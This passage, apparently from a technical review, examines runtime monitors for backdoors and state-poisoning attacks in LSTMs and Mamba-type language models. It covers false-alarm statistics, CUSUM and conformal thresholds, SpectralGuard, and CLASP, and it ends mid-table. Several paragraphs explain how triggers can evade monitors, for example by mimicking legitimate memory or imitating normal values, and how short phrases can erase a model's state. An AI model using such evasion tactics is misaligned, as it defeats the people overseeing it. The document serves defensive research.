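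More varied runs help with rare events such as U-turns, but the user may need a great many. If one grid in 1,000 forces a long U-turn, 350 random runs have a 70% chance of containing none, and even 3,000 runs have a 5% chance. Building grids with dead ends on purpose is more efficient. A minimum–maximum range includes the U-turn's values after a single example, while a 2%/98% range may still exclude them if they occur in less than 2% of the recorded steps. Once the range includes them, a backdoor that produces similar values in the same cells will go undetected. An attacker could aim for this by training the network to store the trigger as if it were a long detour to the left.

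Ranges that depend on elapsed time lose less sensitivity if the cell's value really does track elapsed time. At step 110 the counting cell should be at 44, so even with a tolerance of 2 in either direction the monitor would flag 48. But if the cell counts events that may or may not happen at each step, the normal range at step 110 is 0 to 44, and the monitor would miss a shift from 20 to 24. The measurements by Lu and colleagues show the same difficulty in Mamba-2. A limit for position 4,000 that accommodates the mathematical texts would let the norm for a book rise more than fivefold without being flagged. Setting a range for each step also requires clean runs as long as the longest run in use.

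The user could instead set a separate range for each task or situation, such as mathematics and books, or text inside and outside quotations. The monitor then needs a reliable way to identify the situation. A separate program can count quotation marks or map the dead ends an agent has met. If the monitor infers the situation from the network's own state, a trigger that produces a state similar to a detour's will also get the range meant for detours. An attacker who can choose when to show the trigger can wait for the situation with the widest range.

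If the monitor checks the change at each step instead of the value, long runs raise no alarm, because the counting cell changes by 0.4 per step whether its value is 20 or 200. An LSTM cell cannot gain as much as 1 per step, so a trigger can add less than 0.6 to the usual 0.4 and needs at least seven steps to add an extra 4. The monitor could detect the faster rise during those steps. Afterwards the cell again changes by 0.4 per step, so the monitor can no longer detect the stored trigger.

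*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound on false alarms for a monitor of models that predict paths of movement, assuming that normal data continue to resemble the reference data. Under this assumption, the average time before a false alarm grows at least in proportion to exp(qb), where b is the alarm threshold and q is a positive constant, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to b. If q is 0.5, raising b from 10 to 20 makes the guaranteed time about 150 times longer and roughly doubles the delay. The guarantee does not cover a cell that counts past its calibrated range or a Mamba state that grows with the length of the text, because both break the assumption.

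The remaining option is to change the network so that its state is stable over time, which would let the user calibrate on shorter runs and keep the ranges narrow. With State Passing, Mamba-2 models could handle texts of 32,000 tokens after 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training. Training on longer texts can also teach a model to forget, but Chen and colleagues found that the length required rises with the size of the state. Their 780-million-parameter model still did poorly on long inputs after training on texts of less than 128,000 tokens. State Passing also produced larger states in some heads, so a small shift caused by a trigger might be harder to see there.

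Such training reduces drift but not legitimate memory, since a network still has to store its place in a quotation or a detour. Users who cannot retrain the network cannot apply it themselves, and a supplier who does it for them could be the attacker. Users who can choose the architecture could pick a GRU, whose state cannot grow without limit, but that bound weakens a minimum–maximum rule, as it does for an LSTM's hidden state.

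## How often a monitor raises false alarms, and what they cost

The false-positive rate per run depends on the rate per step and the length of the run. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm with probability a at each of the T steps in a clean run. If the steps are independent, the probability that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − a)ᵀ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)ᵀ

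If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% in a run of 100 steps and 63% in a run of 1,000. In a run of 10,000 steps, a false alarm is almost certain. To keep the chance at 3% for a run of 1,000 steps, the rate per step can be no higher than about 1 in 33,000.

The same arithmetic applies to other monitors. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies detectors that look for the point where a language model starts making things up. The texts had about 120 tokens each, so a false-positive rate of 1% per text required roughly 0.01% per token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a small recurrent monitor that reads a language model's activations at every token. Some harmless test sessions ran to about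 a million tokens. The paper sets the monitor's threshold by the share of whole sessions flagged, because a single false flag can interrupt a session.

### When false alarms come in clusters

The formula overstates the problem if successive steps are similar, as they usually are in an LSTM. When one clean state falls outside the reference range, the next few probably will too, so the false alarms cluster in a few runs instead of spreading over many. In Itkin's recurrent detector, the correlation between scores at neighbouring tokens was 0.94 on text without errors.

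Statisticians describe such clustering with the extremal index θ, which is 1 divided by the average number of threshold crossings in a cluster. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain that for high thresholds a run of T steps behaves roughly like one of θT independent steps. The chance of a false alarm becomes

1 − (1 − a)^(θT)

In one example, each value is the largest of three consecutive random numbers, so a single large number typically causes three crossings in a row and θ is 1/3. With a = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the share of runs with at least one false alarm falls from 63% to 28%. If crossings come in clusters that average 20 steps, it falls to 4.9%. The average number of alarm steps per run is still 1, but about 95% of runs have none and the rest average about 20.

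A user can estimate θ from the gaps between threshold crossings in clean recordings. Köhler, Heckens and Guhr (2026), in *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems*, give the formula

θ = 2 × (average gap)² / (average of the squared gaps)

This assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout, which isn't true of a cell that counts. Without any assumption about correlation, the rate per run can be anywhere between a and Ta (capped at 100%). Here that means from 0.1% to 100%, so a rate per step is a poor guide to the rate per run.

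### Why most alarms may be false

Even a low false-positive rate per run can produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose a monitor for a recurrent network matched the maze detector of Vyas and colleagues, with 92% detection and 3% false positives per run, and one run in 10,000 contained a trigger. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.92) / (0.0001 × 0.92 + 0.9999 × 0.03) ≈ 0.0031

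In a million runs, the monitor would detect 92 of the 100 triggers and raise 29,997 false alarms, so only one alarm in 327 would be real. Detecting all 100 would improve this only to one in 301. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 1 in 10,900 runs.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them affected by two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even software with perfect detection could raise a false alarm on only one record in 100,000. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be. He also expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms, and noted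 that intruders prefer to defeat ordinary electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and a user has no good way to measure it. It is the chance that the network contains a backdoor multiplied by the chance that an attacker triggers it in a given run. If 1% of the networks on a sharing site had backdoors and attackers triggered those in 1% of runs, the rate would be one in 10,000. But attackers choose when to act, so the rate could be much higher in runs where they have more to gain.

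A second check can make alarms far more credible. After one alarm, the odds that a trigger is present are 1 to 326. If an independent check with the same 92% detection rate and 3% false-alarm rate also raised an alarm, the odds would rise to about 1 to 11, and a third independent alarm would raise them to almost 3 to 1. Two checks on the same internal state are unlikely to be independent, because one strange but harmless state can set off both. Replaying the recent inputs with one changed at a time would be a better second check, because it adds information about the cause of the alarm.

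*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested monitors that scored how unfamiliar a robot's observations were and how uncertain its choice of action was. With one kind of threshold, raising an alarm when either score was high caught 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successful runs. Requiring both scores to be high caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs.

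### Waiting for several abnormal steps

Requiring several abnormal steps in a row is a simple way to reduce false alarms. If the steps were independent, a value would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of falling outside its 2nd-to-98th percentile range five times in a row. A monitor tracking 192 values would then have only about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a clean run of 1,000 steps.

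Because memory cells hold their values, the real figure can be far higher. Suppose a value is outside its range in 4% of clean steps and, once outside, has a 90% chance of still being outside at the next step. The probability of five in a row is then

0.04 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.026

or about one in 38. Each value would cause an average of 2.6 false alarms per 1,000 steps. To get back to about 2% per run over all 192 values, the monitor would have to wait for roughly 100 steps. Such a monitor could still detect a backdoor that lasts for the rest of a long run, but only after 100 harmful decisions.

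Pooling scores over a sliding window is a milder version of the same idea. In the robot tests, a monitor that used only the current step flagged most successful runs as failures, and averaging over recent steps gave better results overall. Adding up scores from the whole run could also improve accuracy, mainly because failed runs lasted longer and so built up higher totals, but it made detection much slower.

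### Adding up small departures

A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, takes account of the size of each departure as well as its duration. In the form that *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes, the monitor updates a running total S at each step:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Raise an alarm if S(t) > h.

Here x is the monitored value, μ is its average in clean data, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. A second total tracks downward shifts. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h.

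If a trigger raises a cell's value by three standard deviations, the total grows by about 2.5 per step and passes 4 on the second step. A shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 per step, so the total passes 4 on the ninth step. A 2%/98% range would probably miss this smaller shift, because most of the shifted values would still be inside it. One normal reading lowers the total only a little, whereas it would reset a counter of consecutive steps to zero. Legitimate changes can also increase the total, such as a detour that shifts the cell for 20 steps.

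Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he proved in 1971 that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms must be very rare. Itkin gives the limit that no method can beat in the long run:

average delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the average number of steps before a false alarm, and D measures how much evidence each step provides after the change. The logarithm makes caution cheap in theory. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for his data, which gives a delay of 1.3 tokens when γ is 100. But a γ of 100 means about ten false alarms in a run of 1,000 steps. A rate of 3% per run needs a γ of about 33,000, and the minimum delay is then still only 3 tokens.

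Real detectors are much slower. With γ at 100, Itkin's fastest detector took an average of 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the errors. The theoretical limit assumes that successive observations are independent, and his were not. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) applied CUSUM to reinforcement-learning environments whose behaviour changed partway through, and also found quite high false-alarm rates. Nobody appears to have measured the delay or the false-alarm rate for a backdoored LSTM.

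If the monitor resets the network, it should also reset its own total to zero. Otherwise the evidence from before the reset could immediately cause another alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) resets its detector's total after every alarm so that the detector can find several changes in one drive.

### Setting the threshold from whole clean runs

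The user doesn't have to model the correlation between steps if each clean run counts as a single measurement. The method is a form of conformal prediction, and it works with any score, including a distance or a cumulative sum:

1. Do M clean runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these M scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose δ, the highest acceptable false-positive rate per run.
4. Multiply M + 1 by 1 − δ, round up, and use the score at that position as the threshold.

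If a new clean run comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 positions when ranked with theirs. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most δ. Yang and colleagues did 350 clean runs in each environment. With that many runs and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the score at position 334, the 17th highest.

The lowest false-alarm rate that 350 runs can guarantee is 1 in 351, or 0.28%, with the threshold at the highest score. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 9,999 clean runs. The robot study had ten calibration runs for each of its two real-world tasks, so it could guarantee no better than 1 in 11 there. The rounding in step 4 also matters when samples are small. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. With ten runs and a target of 10%, the uncorrected threshold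 would be the second-highest score, which allows a rate of up to 18%.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of clean runs the user might have collected. For any one set of 350 runs, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.85%, three times the guaranteed figure. Testing on new clean runs reduces this uncertainty slowly. Alfano and colleagues calculated that a monitor with no false alarms in 3,217 sessions could still have a true rate of up to 0.12%.

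The larger problem is that deployed runs may not resemble the calibration runs. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) proves a guarantee of this type for robots, but only for successful runs from the same distribution and no longer than a fixed limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that examples of new tasks are not available at calibration time. Alfano and colleagues set their monitor to flag 5% of harmless sessions, then tested it on other data. It flagged 5.44% of a similar test set, 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of a set of harmless security questions. These rates were close to the target or well below it, but the legitimate long runs that push an LSTM out of its range could easily raise the rate.

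Using a separate threshold for each step makes the monitor more sensitive, but the guarantee no longer holds if the user sets each threshold independently. In the robot study, separate thresholds detected 91% of failures, compared with 59% for a single threshold based on each run's highest score. They also flagged 35% of successful runs, compared with 13% for the single threshold.

### When a reset is worth its cost

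Whether a false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what the monitor does after an alarm. Let r be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of a false reset, and B the net benefit of a reset when the alarm is real. Resetting is better than doing nothing if

rB > (1 − r)F

which is the same as

r > F / (F + B)

The same rule applies to a report, with its own costs and benefits. Suppose these are as follows, in minutes of lost work:

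| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Net benefit if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a person | 1 | 1,000 |
| Full reset | 20 | 1,200 |

The false report costs a minute of someone's attention, while the false reset makes the agent repeat 20 minutes of work. The reset brings more benefit when the alarm is real because it takes effect at once. A report is worthwhile if r is above 1/1,001, or 0.1%. A reset is better than doing nothing if r is above 20/1,220, or 1.6%. But to be better than a report, its extra benefit of 200 minutes must outweigh its extra cost of 19, which requires

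r > 19 / (19 + 200) ≈ 8.7%

With one real alarm in 327, r is 0.31%, so the user should report alarms but not reset automatically. Over a million runs, reporting every alarm would take about 30,000 minutes and save 92,000, while resetting after every alarm would take about 600,000 minutes and save 110,400. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

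The monitor therefore needs a lower threshold for reports and a higher one for resets. If it still detected 92% of triggers at the higher threshold, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1,030 runs for r to reach 8.7%. The lowest rate that 350 clean runs can guarantee is 1 in 351, which would make r about 3%, and a report would still be better than a reset. Even these figures overstate the case for resets, because a higher threshold usually detects fewer triggers. They are also averages over all alarms above the threshold, and the weakest alarms are less likely than average to be real.

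The thresholds depend on how much each response saves or loses. If a person would respond too late to prevent most of the harm, so that a report saved only 100 minutes instead of 1,000, a reset would be better once r passed 1.7%. A false reset also does more harm when the agent is about to use its memory, as at the end of the corridor, than when it has just started a run.

A false partial reset usually does less harm than a false full one, but if it puts the wrong values into a few units during a clean run, it might activate the backdoor that the monitor was meant to stop. Yang and colleagues activated a backdoor this way by hand.

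## Monitors for the recurrent state of Mamba-type language models

In 2026, researchers tested monitors on state space models, the recurrent designs behind language models such as Mamba. These monitors defend against a different attack, in which a short piece of text damages the memory of an ordinary model. As with backdoors, the monitor has to tell a harmful change from normal variation while the model is running.

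### How the input decides what the model keeps

At each token, every layer of a state space model updates its state and computes an output:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here h is the layer's long-term store. It is closer in role to an LSTM's cell state c than to the LSTM's hidden state h, and its values can fall outside the range −1 to 1. Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ sets how much of the input enters, and Cₜ sets what the output takes from the state.

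In older state space models these matrices were the same at every step. Albert Gu and Tri Dao let the input change them in *Mamba* (2023). From each input the model computes a positive step size Δₜ, and then sets

Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA)

where A is a learned diagonal matrix with negative entries. Each entry aᵢ gives one part of the state its own retention factor, exp(Δₜaᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1. If aᵢ is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and a step size of 2 keeps 14%. Mamba-2 is simpler, with a single input-dependent decay factor in each head, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes.

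The retention factor works like an LSTM's forget gate, except that a Mamba layer computes it from the layer's input alone, while the forget gate also depends on the previous hidden state. Anyone who can give the model text therefore has fairly direct control over how much the first layer forgets.

The spectral radius ρ of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Mamba's state-transition matrix is diagonal, so its ρ is the largest absolute value among the diagonal entries, which is the retention factor of the longest-lasting part of the state. If ρ stays constant, at most ρⁿ of the old state remains after n steps. The old state falls to 1% after about 458 steps at ρ = 0.99, 228 at 0.98, 44 at 0.90 and 4 at 0.32. These are upper limits, because other parts of the state fade faster and new inputs interfere with what is left.

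The limit is this simple only because the matrices are diagonal. Two non-diagonal matrices can each have a spectral radius of 0 and a product with a spectral radius of 4, so checking each step separately would give little information about a longer run. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, note that the stability of these models is still poorly understood because the input changes the recurrence at every token.

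### Short inputs that overwrite the memory

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) showed in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that a short phrase can make a Mamba model forget much of the text it has processed. The phrase's tokens make the model forget quickly, and the last token also writes a large amount of new content into the model's state.

Suppose each token in the phrase shrinks the old state to at most a fraction ρ of its size, and the last token adds content of size m. After L tokens, the new content outweighs the old state if

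L > ln(‖h‖ / m) / ln(1/ρ)

where ‖h‖ is the size of the state before the phrase. If the old state is 50 times as large as the new content and each token halves it, six tokens are enough.

This argument covers only one layer, and the rest of the network also matters. Le Mercier and his co-authors used an automated search to find phrases that almost completely replaced the first layer's state, but most of these harmed the model's answers less than phrases written by hand.

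To measure the harm, they gave each model the abstract of a scientific paper, then a phrase, then other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They compared Mamba with Transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens directly instead of relying on a compressed state, and with Jamba, a hybrid of the two designs. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for seven handwritten phrases were:

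| Model | Design | Score with no phrase | Scores with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (2.8 billion parameters) | State space | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (52 billion) | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |

Mamba's average score fell by 62%, but from a low starting point. Its plain accuracy was 61.5% without a phrase. Five of the phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect. Pythia was close to chance even without a phrase, so its score could not fall much. SmolLM3 is better evidence that Transformers resist the attack, but it had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba had not. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no open Mamba model of similar size with that training, so they base their argument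 partly on the mechanism.

Jamba resisted all seven phrases. One phrase from the automated search reduced its score to 0, but that phrase contained an end-of-text marker and also reduced Pythia's score to 0. The clearer evidence against Jamba comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. Adding a distracting passage of this type before the hidden instructions raised the attack's success rate against Jamba from 49.0% to 74.3%. Against two Llama models, which are Transformers, the rate rose from 40.3% to 51.0% for the smaller model and fell from 27.2% to 16.5% for the larger.

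None of these models contained a planted backdoor. The phrases exploit the way an ordinary model forgets, so even a user who trained the model personally would be exposed. Unlike Yang and colleagues' trigger, which made the network store something, these phrases make the model lose information, which could include a safety instruction or a limit on what an agent may do.

The same researchers looked for a signal that a monitor could use. They measured the size of each block's (layer's) output just after the phrase, and reported that in block 29 of 64 it had a correlation of −0.97 with the model's score. This figure seems to predate the correction of a software error, which had cut the first letter off the answers that followed one phrase, so all of them counted as wrong. The published sizes and scores give about −0.97 only if that phrase scores 0. With its corrected score of 0.275, the correlation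 is about −0.1. Some other evidence supports the signal, since a search for phrases that enlarge this output found one that cut the score from 0.275 to 0.117.

### SpectralGuard

Bonetto designed SpectralGuard to detect the forgetting itself. In its basic form it works like this:

1. When a token arrives, the monitor computes Aₜ before the model updates its state.
2. It finds the spectral radius of Aₜ.
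3. It adds this value to a list of the ten most recent ones.
4. If the lowest value on the list is below a threshold, by default 0.30, the monitor records an alert, withholds the output and refuses the state update.
5. Otherwise, the model updates its state and produces its output as usual.

The refusal keeps the token that raised the alarm out of the state, but not the tokens before it. Five tokens with a spectral radius of 0.35 would raise no alarm, yet they would leave only about 0.5% of the old state. The longer list that Bonetto suggests as a defence against slow attacks would not help here, because the rule checks only the lowest value. Multiplying the values on the list would reveal the loss. As written, the procedure also stops at the first alarm. A version that continued to the next token would have to delete the low value from its list, or it would block the next nine tokens too.

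The basic form monitors one layer. A stronger version collects statistics about the spectral radius from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model and passes them to a classifier, which needs labelled examples of attacks. The tests counted whole prompts, half of them attacks. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real and has a maximum of 1:

| Layers monitored | Model size (parameters) | Attacker | False positives per prompt | F1 |
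|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 130 million | Unaware of the monitor | 67.2% | 0.619 |
| One | 1.4 billion | Unaware of the monitor | 67.2% | 0.591 |
| One | 2.8 billion | Unaware of the monitor | 72.4% | 0.650 |
| All 24 | 130 million | Unaware of the monitor | 6% | 0.961 |
| All 24 | 130 million | Knows the threshold | 6% | 0.950 |
| All 24 | 130 million | Imitates normal values in several layers | 10% | 0.842 |

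The single-layer monitor is useless in practice. Half the prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the monitor's F1 at any size.

The 24-layer version detected 245 of 250 attacks and raised 15 false alarms on 250 harmless prompts. It still detected 80% of attacks when the attacker imitated normal values. It slowed the model by about 15%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 600 would be real.

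It is also unclear whether the classifier detects memory loss or scrambled text. In a separate demonstration, an attack lowered the average spectral radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and the model's accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. But the tests at three model sizes compared Wikipedia text with attack prompts made by shuffling words, and the average radius of the two groups differed by less than 0.001 in the monitored layer. Bonetto describes the main test as using the same protocol as these tests, so its F1 of 0.961 may partly reflect an ability to recognise scrambled text.

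A control experiment on GPT-2, a Transformer, adds to this doubt. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompts perfectly separated attacks from harmless text. Bonetto acknowledges this and draws no conclusion about Transformers from the experiment.

For comparison, Bonetto reports an F1 of 0.56 for a monitor of the overall size of the internal values, which is closer to what Yang and colleagues proposed. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detection rate of 51% and a precision of 62% imply a false-positive rate of about 31%, but the paper gives 5%.

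### A guarantee that assumes its conclusion

Bonetto states a theorem that SpectralGuard raises no false alarms on harmless inputs whose spectral radius always stays above the threshold. This does little more than restate the alarm rule, since the monitor raises an alarm only when the radius falls below the threshold. The theorem does not show how many harmless inputs stay above it. It also applies only to the basic threshold rule, not to the 24-layer classifier.

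In Bonetto's measurements, the rates of false alarms and detected attacks depended heavily on the threshold. In one set of tests on the smallest model, a threshold of 0.80 flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts but detected only 63.2% of attacks. At 0.85 the figures were 6.4% and 95.6%, and at 0.90 they were 56.8% and 100%.

The other half of the theorem is a guarantee that the monitor will detect every attack that destroys the model's memory. It depends on the assumption that any attack that reduces accuracy by more than 20% must push the radius below the threshold at some token. Bonetto acknowledges that this assumption is empirical and that an attack might corrupt particular parts of the state without lowering the radius. His results conflict with the assumption at the default threshold of 0.30. In a recall test, accuracy was already below 30% when the radius was under 0.85, so an attack that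 held the radius at 0.5 could do severe damage without triggering an alarm.

The default threshold of 0.30 fails in the other direction on Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and Transformer layers, where harmless prompts had an average radius of 0.294. Bonetto used a threshold of 0.271 for that model and reached an F1 of 0.891. A user would have to calibrate the monitor for each model, as with the reference range of an LSTM.

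### What happened when Bonetto limited the state directly

Bonetto tested whether a low spectral radius causes memory loss by capping the radius of Aₜ. Whenever the radius exceeded the cap, he scaled down the whole matrix to bring the radius to the cap, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Without a cap, the model answered all 100 test items correctly. With a single layer capped, it answered 2% correctly at a cap of 0.99 and 1% at 0.95. With all 24 layers capped, it answered none correctly at any cap tested.

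This collapse shows that the model depends on its retention factors, but it seems too large to come from memory loss alone. In the recall test, accuracy was above 80% when the radius was naturally 0.95 or higher. The cap may also have disrupted the model in another way, since the scaling shrinks even the parts of the state that were never near the cap. A useful control would have been to disturb the matrix by a similar amount without shortening the model's memory.

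Bonetto also did not measure the model's accuracy after a single reset or a single refused update.

### CLASP

A monitor can also check a document before the main model reads it. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, built a scanner of this type for a company that uses a language model to screen job applicants' résumés:

1. A separate Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters reads the document.
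2. At each token, the program records values from 26 of the model's 64 blocks. These are 45 individual values that tend to change during an attack, plus 14 summary statistics for each block, such as the mean and the maximum.
3. A classifier made of many decision trees uses these 409 numbers, or the 200 most useful ones, to estimate the probability that the token belongs to an attack.
4. If any token's probability exceeds a threshold, the program flags the document.

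The recorded values are the outputs of the blocks, which depend on the recurrent state but are not the state itself.

The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions. One was clean, one contained one or two of 15 attack phrases, and one contained harmless phrases of similar form in the same places. The third version was there to stop the classifier from simply detecting that someone had inserted a line. With 200 numbers per token, the F1 scores were:

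| Phrases in the test | F1 per document | F1 per token |
|---|---|---|
| All known from training | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| One phrase left out of training (average of 15 tests) | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| New family: direct orders to forget | 94.3% | 78.2% |
| New family: fake system messages | 98.3% | 80.7% |
| New family: control markers and safety wording | 82.2% | 78.7% |

The per-document average for the three new families was 91.6%. In the hardest case, the published precision and detection rate imply that CLASP flagged about 9% of attack-free documents, compared with about 0.4% when all the phrases were known. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each test after seeing its results. The best per-token threshold was much lower for new families than for known phrases, so a user who set the threshold using known phrases would miss more of the new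 ones.

CLASP gives the classifier no numbers from earlier tokens, because with them it could memorise the 15 phrases as sequences and then fail on new ones. The drawback is that the first word of a phrase is often ambiguous. "System:" can introduce an attack or a list of someone's computer skills, and the classifier must label it without the words that follow. Typical false alarms involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and the word "Write". Earlier text still has some influence, because Mamba's output at each token depends on the state it has built up so far.

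The corrected results of the poisoning study cast doubt on Le Mercier and colleagues' argument that CLASP detects corruption of the state rather than particular wording. CLASP's 15 attack phrases include the two that had no significant effect on Mamba's answers. One phrase labelled harmless, a fake answer confirming that the model had kept everything, lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 points for its malicious counterpart. CLASP's labels therefore only partly match the damage, and the classifier may have learned something about the meaning of the phrases.

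The scanner processes 1,032 tokens per second, or an average résumé in about 1.2 seconds, which is fast enough for its purpose. But nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works. Results from another detector suggest that such a test matters. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses a state space model to recognise prompts that try to get round a language model's safety rules. An attacker who replaced words one at a time, without access to the detector's internal values, evaded it with 93.3% of direct requests, and an attacker with access evaded it with all of them. Both failed when the requests were wrapped in a longer template, which spread the suspicious content over many tokens.

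That detector is also very sensitive to its threshold. At the default setting, it flagged 55.7% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. A higher threshold cut this to 1.0% while the detector still caught 99.0% of the attacks.

### Planted backdoors in state space models

Neither SpectralGuard nor CLASP is likely to detect a backdoor like the one in Yang and colleagues' grid world. A model needs a high retention factor to retain a trigger, but SpectralGuard raises an alarm when the factor is low. CLASP uses a separate Mamba model that does not contain the backdoor, so a trigger that looks like ordinary text would have no special effect on it. A monitor for planted backdoors has to read the internal values of the suspect model.

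Most published work on planted backdoors in state space models concerns images. These models process an image as a sequence of patches, so the state only has to carry a trigger from one patch to later ones. *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks* compared four designs and found VMamba, an image model related to Mamba, the least susceptible to existing backdoor attacks. *BadViM* (2025) found similar resistance in another such model and attributes it to the repeated state updates, which weaken a small isolated trigger before it can affect the result.

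That protection is limited, because both papers also present successful new attacks. The attack in *BadViM* spreads its trigger over the image's frequencies instead of placing it in one spot, and manipulates the hidden state directly. Checking the training data carefully may not be enough either. Slutzky and Alexander (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* that certain correctly labelled examples can ruin a state space model's ability to generalise. This is general damage and not a backdoor with a trigger, but a defender who looked only for false labels would miss these examples.

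No published study appears to have tested a state monitor on a planted backdoor in a Mamba-type language model. The recurrence does offer one advantage over an LSTM for such a test. The direct contribution of token k to a layer's state at a later step t is

AₜAₜ₋₁ … Aₖ₊₁Bₖxₖ

A user with access to the model could calculate how much of each earlier token remains in each layer, and examine the tokens that persist unusually long. An LSTM's gates make this calculation much harder. The result would not be conclusive, because a later layer can store its own copy of the information. Long retention is not suspicious in itself, since Chen and colleagues found it in a clean Mamba-2 model.

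## Comparison with other runtime defences against backdoors

Several other defences can run alongside a deployed network. Some clean the inputs, some correct the agent's behaviour, and some monitor the internal activity of networks without recurrent state. They differ in how long they have to act. A defence that works only while the trigger is present would have had a single step to stop the grid-world attack.

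### Cleaning the inputs

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed removing triggers from observations before the agent receives them. The user records observations from clean runs and finds the directions in which they vary most, which together form a safe subspace. The method then discards whatever part of a new observation lies outside this subspace. If the columns of the matrix U are the directions the user keeps, each observation x becomes

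x̂ = UUᵀx

Suppose an image has two pixels that are always equally bright in clean runs. The defence keeps only the direction in which both brighten and darken together. A trigger that lights up just one pixel, written (1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5), which removes the difference between the pixels.

This method changes every observation without deciding whether a trigger is present, so it raises no alarms but can make the agent perform worse in clean runs. *Plan2Cleanse* used it as a comparison on two Atari games in which the trigger was a small patch in the image. Without the patch, the projection lowered the backdoored agent's average score from 1.000 to 0.973 in Pong and from 22.93 to 21.46 in Breakout. With the patch, it raised the score from 0.033 to 0.973 in Pong and from 16.25 to 21.46 in Breakout.

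The projection fails when the trigger resembles a normal observation, as Vyas and colleagues showed in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall. The projection removed a white 3×3 square in the corner of the screen, which never appears in the game, but it did not remove a trigger that consisted of a missing brick. That gap cannot occur under the game's rules, but missing bricks are normal in Breakout, so the safe subspace probably has to include them. The agent performed no better with the projection than without it, and keeping more or fewer directions made little difference. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

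*Recover Triggered States* describes a defence that replaces only suspicious observations. A second network predicts each observation from the previous one and the agent's last action:

ŝₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The user trains a predictor on 50,000 steps from clean runs and does not need to know the trigger. If the distance between the predicted observation ŝₜ and the actual observation sₜ exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the prediction instead.

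A prediction can be close to the true observation and still make the agent act differently. The training therefore penalises errors in both the observation and the resulting action. For one agent, this raised the average observation error from 0.17 to 0.31 but cut the average action error from 0.35 to 0.08.

The tests used two versions of an agent that controls a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives the share of their normal score that they kept, on average, when the trigger appeared in every 20 steps:

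| Protection | Trigger present for one step | Trigger present for two steps in a row |
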